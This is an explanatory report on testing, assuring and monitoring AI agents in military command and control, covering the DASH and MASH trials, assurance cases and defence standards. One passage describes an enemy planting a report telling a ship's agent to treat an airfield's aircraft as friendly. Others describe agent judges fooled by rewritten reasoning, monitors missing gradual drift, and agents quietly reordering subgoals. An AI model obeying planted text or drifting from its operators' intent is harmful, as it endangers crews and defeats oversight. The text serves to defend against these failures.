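Experiments with people are slow. The Hanabi sessions at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for example, took up to two and a half hours per participant. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore built simulated partners from records of human games. Chirra and colleagues report that there were more than 147,000 of these games. Developers can test an agent with the simulated partners but can't download them, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to them.

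Simulated operators could do much of the early testing in a naval trial. They could play the same scenario 1,000 times, identify which of 20 versions of an agent aren't worth testing with officers, and show overnight whether an update has made coordination worse. They could also encounter failures too rare to wait for in a trial with a crew.

However, the result depends on which simulated person the testers choose. In Hanabi, an older learning method and Claude Fable 5.1's unaided programs scored about the same with the partners trained on human games, at 19.70 and 19.34 points. With the bot that follows human players' written conventions, the older method scored only 5.19, while the programs scored 14.87.

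A simulated operator's behaviour is also limited by its data and design. Records of people playing with other people don't show how they would treat a machine, and a program trained on those records won't give up on an annoying agent as some of the Hanabi players did. It won't get tired, learn to check less because the agent is usually right, or worry about being held responsible for a death. Armed forces have nothing close to 147,000 recordings of officers defending ships. They can use simulated operators to choose which agents to test, but they need real operators to measure workload, trust and team gain.

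### Measures beyond the score

Two teams can get the same score for different reasons. One may work well throughout, while the other coordinates poorly but relies on an excellent agent, and would collapse if that agent failed. A trial should therefore record how the team works as well as what it achieves.

| Measure | What testers can record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | How long each party waits for the other, and how often they duplicate or obstruct each other's work | A team can carry out a bad plan smoothly |
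| Communication | Questions and answers, the share of messages that the receiver acts on, and whether operators can say what the agent intends | Less talk may mean better understanding or fewer checks |
| Recovery | The time from a planted failure until the team has a workable plan again | Crews recover faster if they expect a failure |
| Reliance | How often operators accept wrong advice and reject right advice | Both rates depend on how obvious the mistakes are |

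To test how well a crew recovers when the agent fails, testers need to cause a failure that lasts. They might cut the agent's link to the radar for ten minutes, then measure how long the crew take to notice, how many contacts the crew lose in the meantime, and whether they start relying on the agent again too early. A crew that has always worked with the agent may do worse during those ten minutes than a crew that has never had one. An average over the whole trial would hide this difference.

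Questionnaires can capture how operators view the teamwork. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two scales, one for how cooperative people find a partner and one for how far they feel part of a team, using data from 409 participants. In one of its three studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learning agent. The rounds with another person provide a baseline, because a score of 4 out of 7 for an agent is hard to interpret without knowing how the same people rate each other. Military testers could get a similar baseline by having a human planner replace the agent in some runs.

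### DASH: three trials in 2025

The US Air Force tests planning software in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The trials take place in Las Vegas, and most last two weeks. Programmers from six companies, and usually a military team, write software beside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each trial in 2025 dealt with one of them.

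The trials have used the same basic comparison from the start. According to Executive Gov, battle managers in the first trial, in April 2025, worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. This design compares people with human-agent teams, but a full test would also compare those teams with agents working alone. Because the runs without the software came first, practice could also explain part of any improvement.

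DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. Henley reports in an official press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. That was far more than a person could check, so the operators depended on the software's ranking.

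Officials gave different figures for the improvement. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project behind the trials, puts it at sixteen times the speed and thirty times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times as fast. The two may have been describing different tools or parts of the job, but the size of the effect is unclear.

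The general added that some of the software's options were not viable. It might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Henley's release mentions a final comparison of people alone with people using the software, and measurements of their workload, but the figures in the release describe the software.

DASH 3, held in September 2025, covered generating whole courses of action, such as an air strike with its route, refuelling and supporting aircraft. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley reports the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

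| | Time to produce plans | Plans that were viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software alone | Under one minute, or "up to 90% faster" | 97% for the best tool |
| Operators using the software | No figure | No figure |

Nobody can calculate the team gain without the third row. If operators with the best tool had produced viable plans 90% of the time, they would have done 42 points better than operators without the software and 7 points worse than the software alone. Some operators' comments suggest that they could improve the software's plans. One lieutenant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions", good starting points that still needed work. An operator may have improved a plan that the judges already counted as viable, but a count of viable plans wouldn't show the improvement.

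The comparison between 48% and 97% also needs care. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* quotes Ohlund as saying that the trial deliberately took operators outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare as well as aircraft. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Operators also had to remember about 20 pages of briefing documents and use unclassified substitutes for the systems they knew. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could read them.

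The 97% is also the figure for the best of several tools, whereas the 48% is for people overall. The top performer in any group is partly lucky, so the Air Force should test that tool again on new problems. The simulation also largely left out weather, and staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The result is thus weak evidence that the software had stopped making the kind of mistake it made with infrared weapons and cloud in DASH 2.

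The trial still gives good reason to think that software can produce acceptable plans much faster than stressed operators can. Operators facing an unfamiliar problem under pressure are the ones who need help, and 48% is a poor result whatever the cause. But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

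### MASH and the trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected software from the three earlier trials in a larger trial called MASH. One tool proposed what to do about a target, the next chose the means, and a third built the courses of action. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes a program called the orchestrator, which let tools from competing companies exchange data so that the Air Force could replace one without rebuilding the others.

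Chaining tools makes testing them together more important. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and none can correct another's mistakes, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time. An operator who looks only at the final plan may not notice that the first tool misread the target. A test of MASH would therefore need planted errors at each stage.

In the best-known result from MASH, a captain reported that their team used the software to complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Unlike the DASH 3 figures, this result describes people using the tools. But it comes from one team, which had a week to practise while the programmers improved the software. The captain called the options accurate, but Henley's release gives no error rate for them, and the gain in speed may not make up for worse plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space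 Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

In a later DASH experiment, announced on 8 September (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*), a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's research laboratory measured runs with and without the companies' software and immediately showed the results to crews and programmers. The laboratory's leader for the trial said that a well-designed human–machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. The release includes no figures for workload, speed or plan quality, so outsiders can't check this claim.

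The Air Force could calculate team gain with few changes to these trials, because it already measures crews with and without the software. To get the missing solo result, judges who don't know where a plan came from could also score the software's top-ranked plan before any operator edits it. If half the crews used the software first, practice would no longer give it an advantage. Scoring will become harder, though, because Ohlund wants future trials to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The judges would then have to agree beforehand on a range of acceptable plans, and several would need to score each plan independently to show how much they disagree.

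## Approving agents for service and retesting them

A navy needs more than a well-designed trial to decide whether to use an agent at sea. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing produces data under stated conditions, and evaluation compares the data with stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs the evaluation against military need, cost and schedule to decide whether to field the system.

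An *assurance case* sets out for the approving authority why the tests justify the decision. It consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence for or against them, and an argument connecting the two. The argument gives the reasons why results from a simulator, with one crew and one version of the software, should hold for a ship on patrol. It is the easiest part to neglect, because a file of claims and test results looks complete without it.

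### A case for an agent that keeps the air picture

Suppose a navy wants an agent to maintain a frigate's picture of nearby aircraft across watch changes. The agent queries radars, transponder receivers and other ships, labels each aircraft, and stores a record of earlier events so that the relieving officer receives an up-to-date picture. A short assurance case for this agent might look like this.

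| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely hands over a hostile aircraft labelled as an airliner | Simulated watch changes, scored against the simulator's record | The simulated traffic and sensor errors resemble those in the patrol area |
| The relieving officer can tell which labels the agent inferred | Questions to officers during a freeze, ten minutes into the watch | The officers in the trial were as tired and as well trained as those at sea |
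| A label that an officer corrects stays corrected | Searches of the agent's memory and later summaries, an hour and a day after the correction | The agent's memory was as full in the trial as it will be after a month at sea |
| The crew can rebuild the picture if the agent fails | Unannounced shutdowns | Crews at sea will practise without the agent as often as the trial crews did |

Identical evidence can support a strong claim or a weak one, depending on the argument. Suppose testers stage 300 watch changes and find no hostile aircraft labelled as an airliner. After *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

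1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is about 1% for 300 trials. But this agent carries its memory from one watch to the next. If the 300 watch changes came from ten simulated patrols of 30 each, they weren't independent, since one early mistake could affect a whole patrol. Counting each patrol as a single trial, the testers can say only that fewer than about 26% of patrols would include such a failure.

### Eight assumptions about the system under test

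To assess how well existing testing methods suit agents, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions behind these practices, in four groups. *Specifiability* means that testers can describe the system well enough in advance to design tests for it. *Stability* means that the description stays true. *Composability* means that testers can use results for the parts to judge the whole. *Supervisability* means that an operator can act as a control on the system. The examples here apply the assumptions to the air-picture agent.

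| Group | What testers assume | How the agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Similar requests lead to similar behaviour, so a sample can represent the rest | "Check that aircraft" may lead to a database query, or to switching on a radar that reveals the ship |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and ships to query |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms stay the same | An allied ship joins during the patrol and offers its data |
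| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results remain valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts behave in the group as they did alone | Another agent's messages replace the inputs that testers supplied |
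| Supervisability | The operator understands the agent and has the authority and time to step in | The agent changes, acts quickly and passes work to other agents |

Tool use makes experiments harder to interpret. If the agent queries different sensors in fog and in clear weather, testers who find worse labels in fog can't easily tell whether the fog or the choice of sensors is the cause. An agent can also follow text it retrieves as if it were an instruction. An enemy might plant a report containing the words "treat aircraft from this airfield as friendly", and software that checks only the report's format would accept it.

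A new software version usually triggers retesting, but the agent's memory can change its behaviour without triggering a retest, because the ship's records still show an unchanged system. Freezing the memory would keep the old evidence valid, but the agent could then no longer carry a picture of the situation from one watch to the next, which is the ability the navy wanted it for.

When an agent's subgoals change, testers have no fixed standard to judge it against. For example, a ship's agent might stop identifying distant aircraft to concentrate on those heading for the ship. Testers could not tell from its behaviour whether it had responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the captain's intent. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of such drift but no standard one.

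These weaknesses were mostly inferred from how agents and test methods work, without tests to confirm them. The evidence also came mainly from public documents, so classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems. The point about memory needs little further proof, because an agent that uses stored information can obviously change as the store changes, but only testing can show how often military agents misread their goals.

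### Ten narrower claims and a missing one

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature.

Three of these claims concern what can be specified. The first is that the agent is fit for a limited role in stated conditions, such as keeping the air picture on a peacetime patrol in one sea area. Makers of driverless cars already define their tests by types of road, weather and speed, but an enemy has good reason to create conditions that the navy left out. The second is that testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right. They can use another language model to judge the steps, but in one study cited by Richard and colleagues, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing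 its actions raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider model judges better suited to sorting cases for review than to certification. The third is that software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent carries them out. This works for rules such as "never transmit without approval" but not for "use good judgment".

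Three test requirements concern the agent's stability. Testers should be able to distinguish a real change in its behaviour from ordinary variation, which they can measure by running the same task repeatedly from the same starting memory. They should also be able to trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified, which they can do by replaying a recorded run and altering one stored item at a time. Finally, an authorised correction should reach every place that depends on the wrong information before the error affects the mission. If an officer corrects an aircraft's label but the agent has already copied the old label into a summary, the mistake may return at the next watch change.

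The last four concern groups of agents, which can fail together even when each agent has passed its own tests. Testers would need to show how far the group's behaviour departs from what the separate tests predicted. They would also need to show that they can observe and test the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect abilities or goals that arise only in the group.

None of the ten claims covers whether an officer can supervise the agent, so a navy could support all ten for an agent whose operators approve everything they see. Richard and colleagues identify supervisability as an assumption under strain but don't assess it, because it is a property of the operator and the system together and testing it requires studies with human subjects. Supervisability also depends on the stability claims, which supply the performance baseline for judging an officer's reliance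 on the agent. They call this omission the largest gap and write that, until someone fills it, the official commitment to human oversight rests on an operator being present, with no evidence that the operator exercises oversight.

Testers can run such studies using freeze tests, planted errors and unannounced failures, all of which researchers have tried with other kinds of automation. Keeping the results current is harder, because they describe a crew working with one version of an agent and may go out of date when the crew or the agent changes.

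### Human readiness levels

Several official instruments already include questions about the operator. *Human readiness levels* grade, from 1 to 9, how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. They run alongside the technology readiness levels that NASA devised in the 1970s. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* gives the example of level 4, when engineers are testing components in a laboratory. Human factors specialists should therefore be modelling the work, testing parts of the task with people and comparing candidate designs. A project has to document its evidence before moving up a level.

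Advocates of the scale cite the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. Its designers assumed that soldiers would operate it perfectly, but firing it took 18 steps, and its chance of a kill was about 30% lower when soldiers used it. The designers could have shortened the sequence if they had tested it with soldiers early on.

The standard, ANSI/HFES 400, dates from 2021. The US Department of Defense adopted it in August 2025 (*DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). Its five-year review was due in 2026, and in June of that year a standards catalogue still listed HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) as the current edition.

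The Human Readiness Level scale makes it harder for a programme to postpone work with users until the design is fixed. However, Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard defines the levels but gives no process for producing the data behind a rating, so a rating's quality depends on the organisation's own tests. For an agent that learns from its notes, a rating should also include the version and age of the memory used in user tests, because a level 9 rating from March may be a poor guide to how the agent works in September.

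### What American, British and NATO guidance requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the most specific American questions for testers. It covers *operational testing*, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react before it harms the mission. These evaluations come close to testing supervisability, but the manual sets no pass mark for them.

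But the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The department plans to extend it when test procedures for them mature. The manual's detailed procedures therefore don't cover an agent built on a language model, even though the manual tells test planners to allow for hallucinations.

The only evidence that the manual was still in force in late 2026 is indirect. The June 2026 version of the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no replacement for the manual's parent instruction, which a newer Department of Defense instruction on testing cyber capabilities still cites.

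Two US Department of Defense guidebooks cover *developmental testing*, which takes place while engineers are still building the system. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing calibrated trust, human–machine teaming and emergent behaviour. Its companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, followed in September 2025.

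The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, has a wider scope and applies to every defence project that includes AI. Projects must involve users in testing, including after software updates and retraining. They must also analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, to show that people remain accountable for, and in control of, the system's effects. Crew training should include unusual situations that force a return to older ways of working.

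The directive may be less demanding in practice than on paper. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The directive also refers military projects to the ministry's general human factors policy, which does not specifically address AI. In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre added a practical handbook. Whittaker reports in *AI and Defence* that the handbook treats assurance as a repeated cycle and provides templates for "system cards", which record the risks of a whole system and its surroundings rather than of the model alone. The UK Ministry of Defence still described JSP 936 as its principal AI policy framework in October 2025. The November 2024 edition was due for review within two years, so project teams should check for a successor.

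NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use require "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they include no method for measuring either. According to JSP 936, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard in late 2024. A common standard would help a coalition crew decide whether to rely on another country's agent.

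### The promise made for Agent Network

The Pentagon's promises about Agent Network, its set of intelligence-scanning agents, leave much open. The US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the system on 25 June 2026. Agent Network is meant to give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the agents will not select or strike targets by themselves and commanders will stay in charge of every decision. It promises both "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding and "aggressive timelines". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

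In assurance-case terms, the announcement makes claims without evidence or an argument. It includes no test results or acceptance criteria, and it doesn't say who will judge whether the testing was enough. Such omissions are normal when a programme launches and don't show that the testing will be poor. The project draws on leading AI companies, so its agents presumably use generative models, which the Pentagon's operational test manual excludes. The department would then have to test them under its general rules or new procedures.

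The evidence published since June gives reasons for caution. Richard and colleagues' doubts about broad claims apply to systems of this kind, though they did not assess Agent Network. The Air Force's September release on DASH, a separate effort, contains no performance figures to weigh against those doubts.

The Pentagon could support the claim that commanders remain in charge by publishing how many planted errors they catch, how long they spend on each option, and how often and why they reject one.

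### What to log and when evidence expires

Some evidence about an agent can come only from using it, so the decision to put it into service must stay open to revision. Richard and colleagues call this decision a "continuing act". The decision depends on a log that lets someone reconstruct what the agent did and what the operator could have known.

The air-picture agent's log should identify the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and include regular copies of the agent's memory. It should record every source the agent queried and when, and where each stored item came from. It should also show what the officer saw, accepted, rejected and corrected, and how long each decision took. Without these entries, investigators could establish that the agent mislabelled an aircraft but not whether the officer had a fair chance to notice.

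A navy could then decide in advance which changes cancel which evidence.

| What changes | Evidence that expires | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Nearly all of it, including results with operators | The main trials, with crews and planted errors |
| Engineers connect a new tool or data source | Results about inputs and limits | Tests of what the agent can now reach and whether its limits still hold |
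| Another agent joins | Results for the whole group | Group trials, even if the new agent passed alone |
| The ship enters a different region or faces a new threat | Results tied to the old conditions | Scenarios based on the new ones |
| The display or the crew's training changes | Operators' awareness, reliance and recovery times | Trials with representative crews |
| The memory grows | All results, gradually | Comparisons with the approved agent at fixed intervals |

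For the last of these, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of the inputs from the patrol. If its responses differ from those of the agent at sea by more than normal variation, the agent at sea has changed. That agent may have learned something useful, so a person still has to judge the change.

Monitoring software also needs to compare the agent's current error rate with its rate at approval. Suppose the agent mislabels 2% of aircraft at approval, and this rate rises by 0.3 percentage points a week. It will reach 5% in ten weeks, but a monitor that raises an alarm only when the rate jumps by a full point from one week to the next will never raise one. If the monitor compared each week with the original 2% instead, it would raise the alarm in the fourth week.

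The people who respond to the alarm need clear authority. Under the American manual, the programme manager sets the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and the test organisations must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires the unit to take it out of use until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. That level depends on the remaining ethical risk. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, and minor ones stay within the organisation concerned.

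It makes sense for an agent on a ship to be easier to stop than to restart. The officer of the watch should be able to switch it off at once, while the authority that approved it decides when it may return to service. Any uncertainty that testers couldn't remove also needs a named owner and an expiry date, because a temporary exception can otherwise continue until someone questions it.

### Whether testing slows fielding too much

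A serious objection from armed forces is that an agent may be out of date before they approve it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) states that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its advantage. If a supplier releases a better model every two months and a full retest takes three, a crew that waits for each retest will always be using an old version. Delay can also lead to deaths if the crew's existing tools are worse than the agent awaiting approval.

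CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) observes that recent British reforms have sped up procurement but may not have addressed the issues specific to AI. The ministry's letter does include a plan to explore, with the UK's AI Security Institute, ways to evaluate any model rapidly for any task. Quick model tests would shorten part of the approval process, but they would not show how an officer uses the agent during a night shift.

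The best reply to the objection is *staged use*, in which the navy collects evidence in service while limiting the harm from mistakes. At first, the air-picture agent could run with its output hidden from the crew, so engineers could compare its labels with the crew's. Officers could then use it beside their normal display, later rely on it in quiet waters, and only after that rely on it in a crisis. With six watch changes a day, a 60-day patrol would provide 360 real handovers, although the agent would have one continuous memory across all of them.

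The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a limited range of future changes to a medical device in advance, together with the tests each change will need. A navy could save time on updates in a similar way. It could let a supplier improve the wording of the agent's summaries after a short test, while a new model or a connection to a weapon would need a new approval decision.

Staged use also has gaps. While the agent runs unseen, nobody learns whether officers can supervise it, and quiet patrols reveal little about how it would respond to an enemy feeding it false reports. Simulated attacks with real crews must therefore continue alongside the patrols. Crews may also come to depend on the agent before the evidence is complete, which makes it hard to withdraw. The navy should set the conditions for moving to the next stage, and for returning to an earlier one, before the first ship sails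 with the agent aboard.
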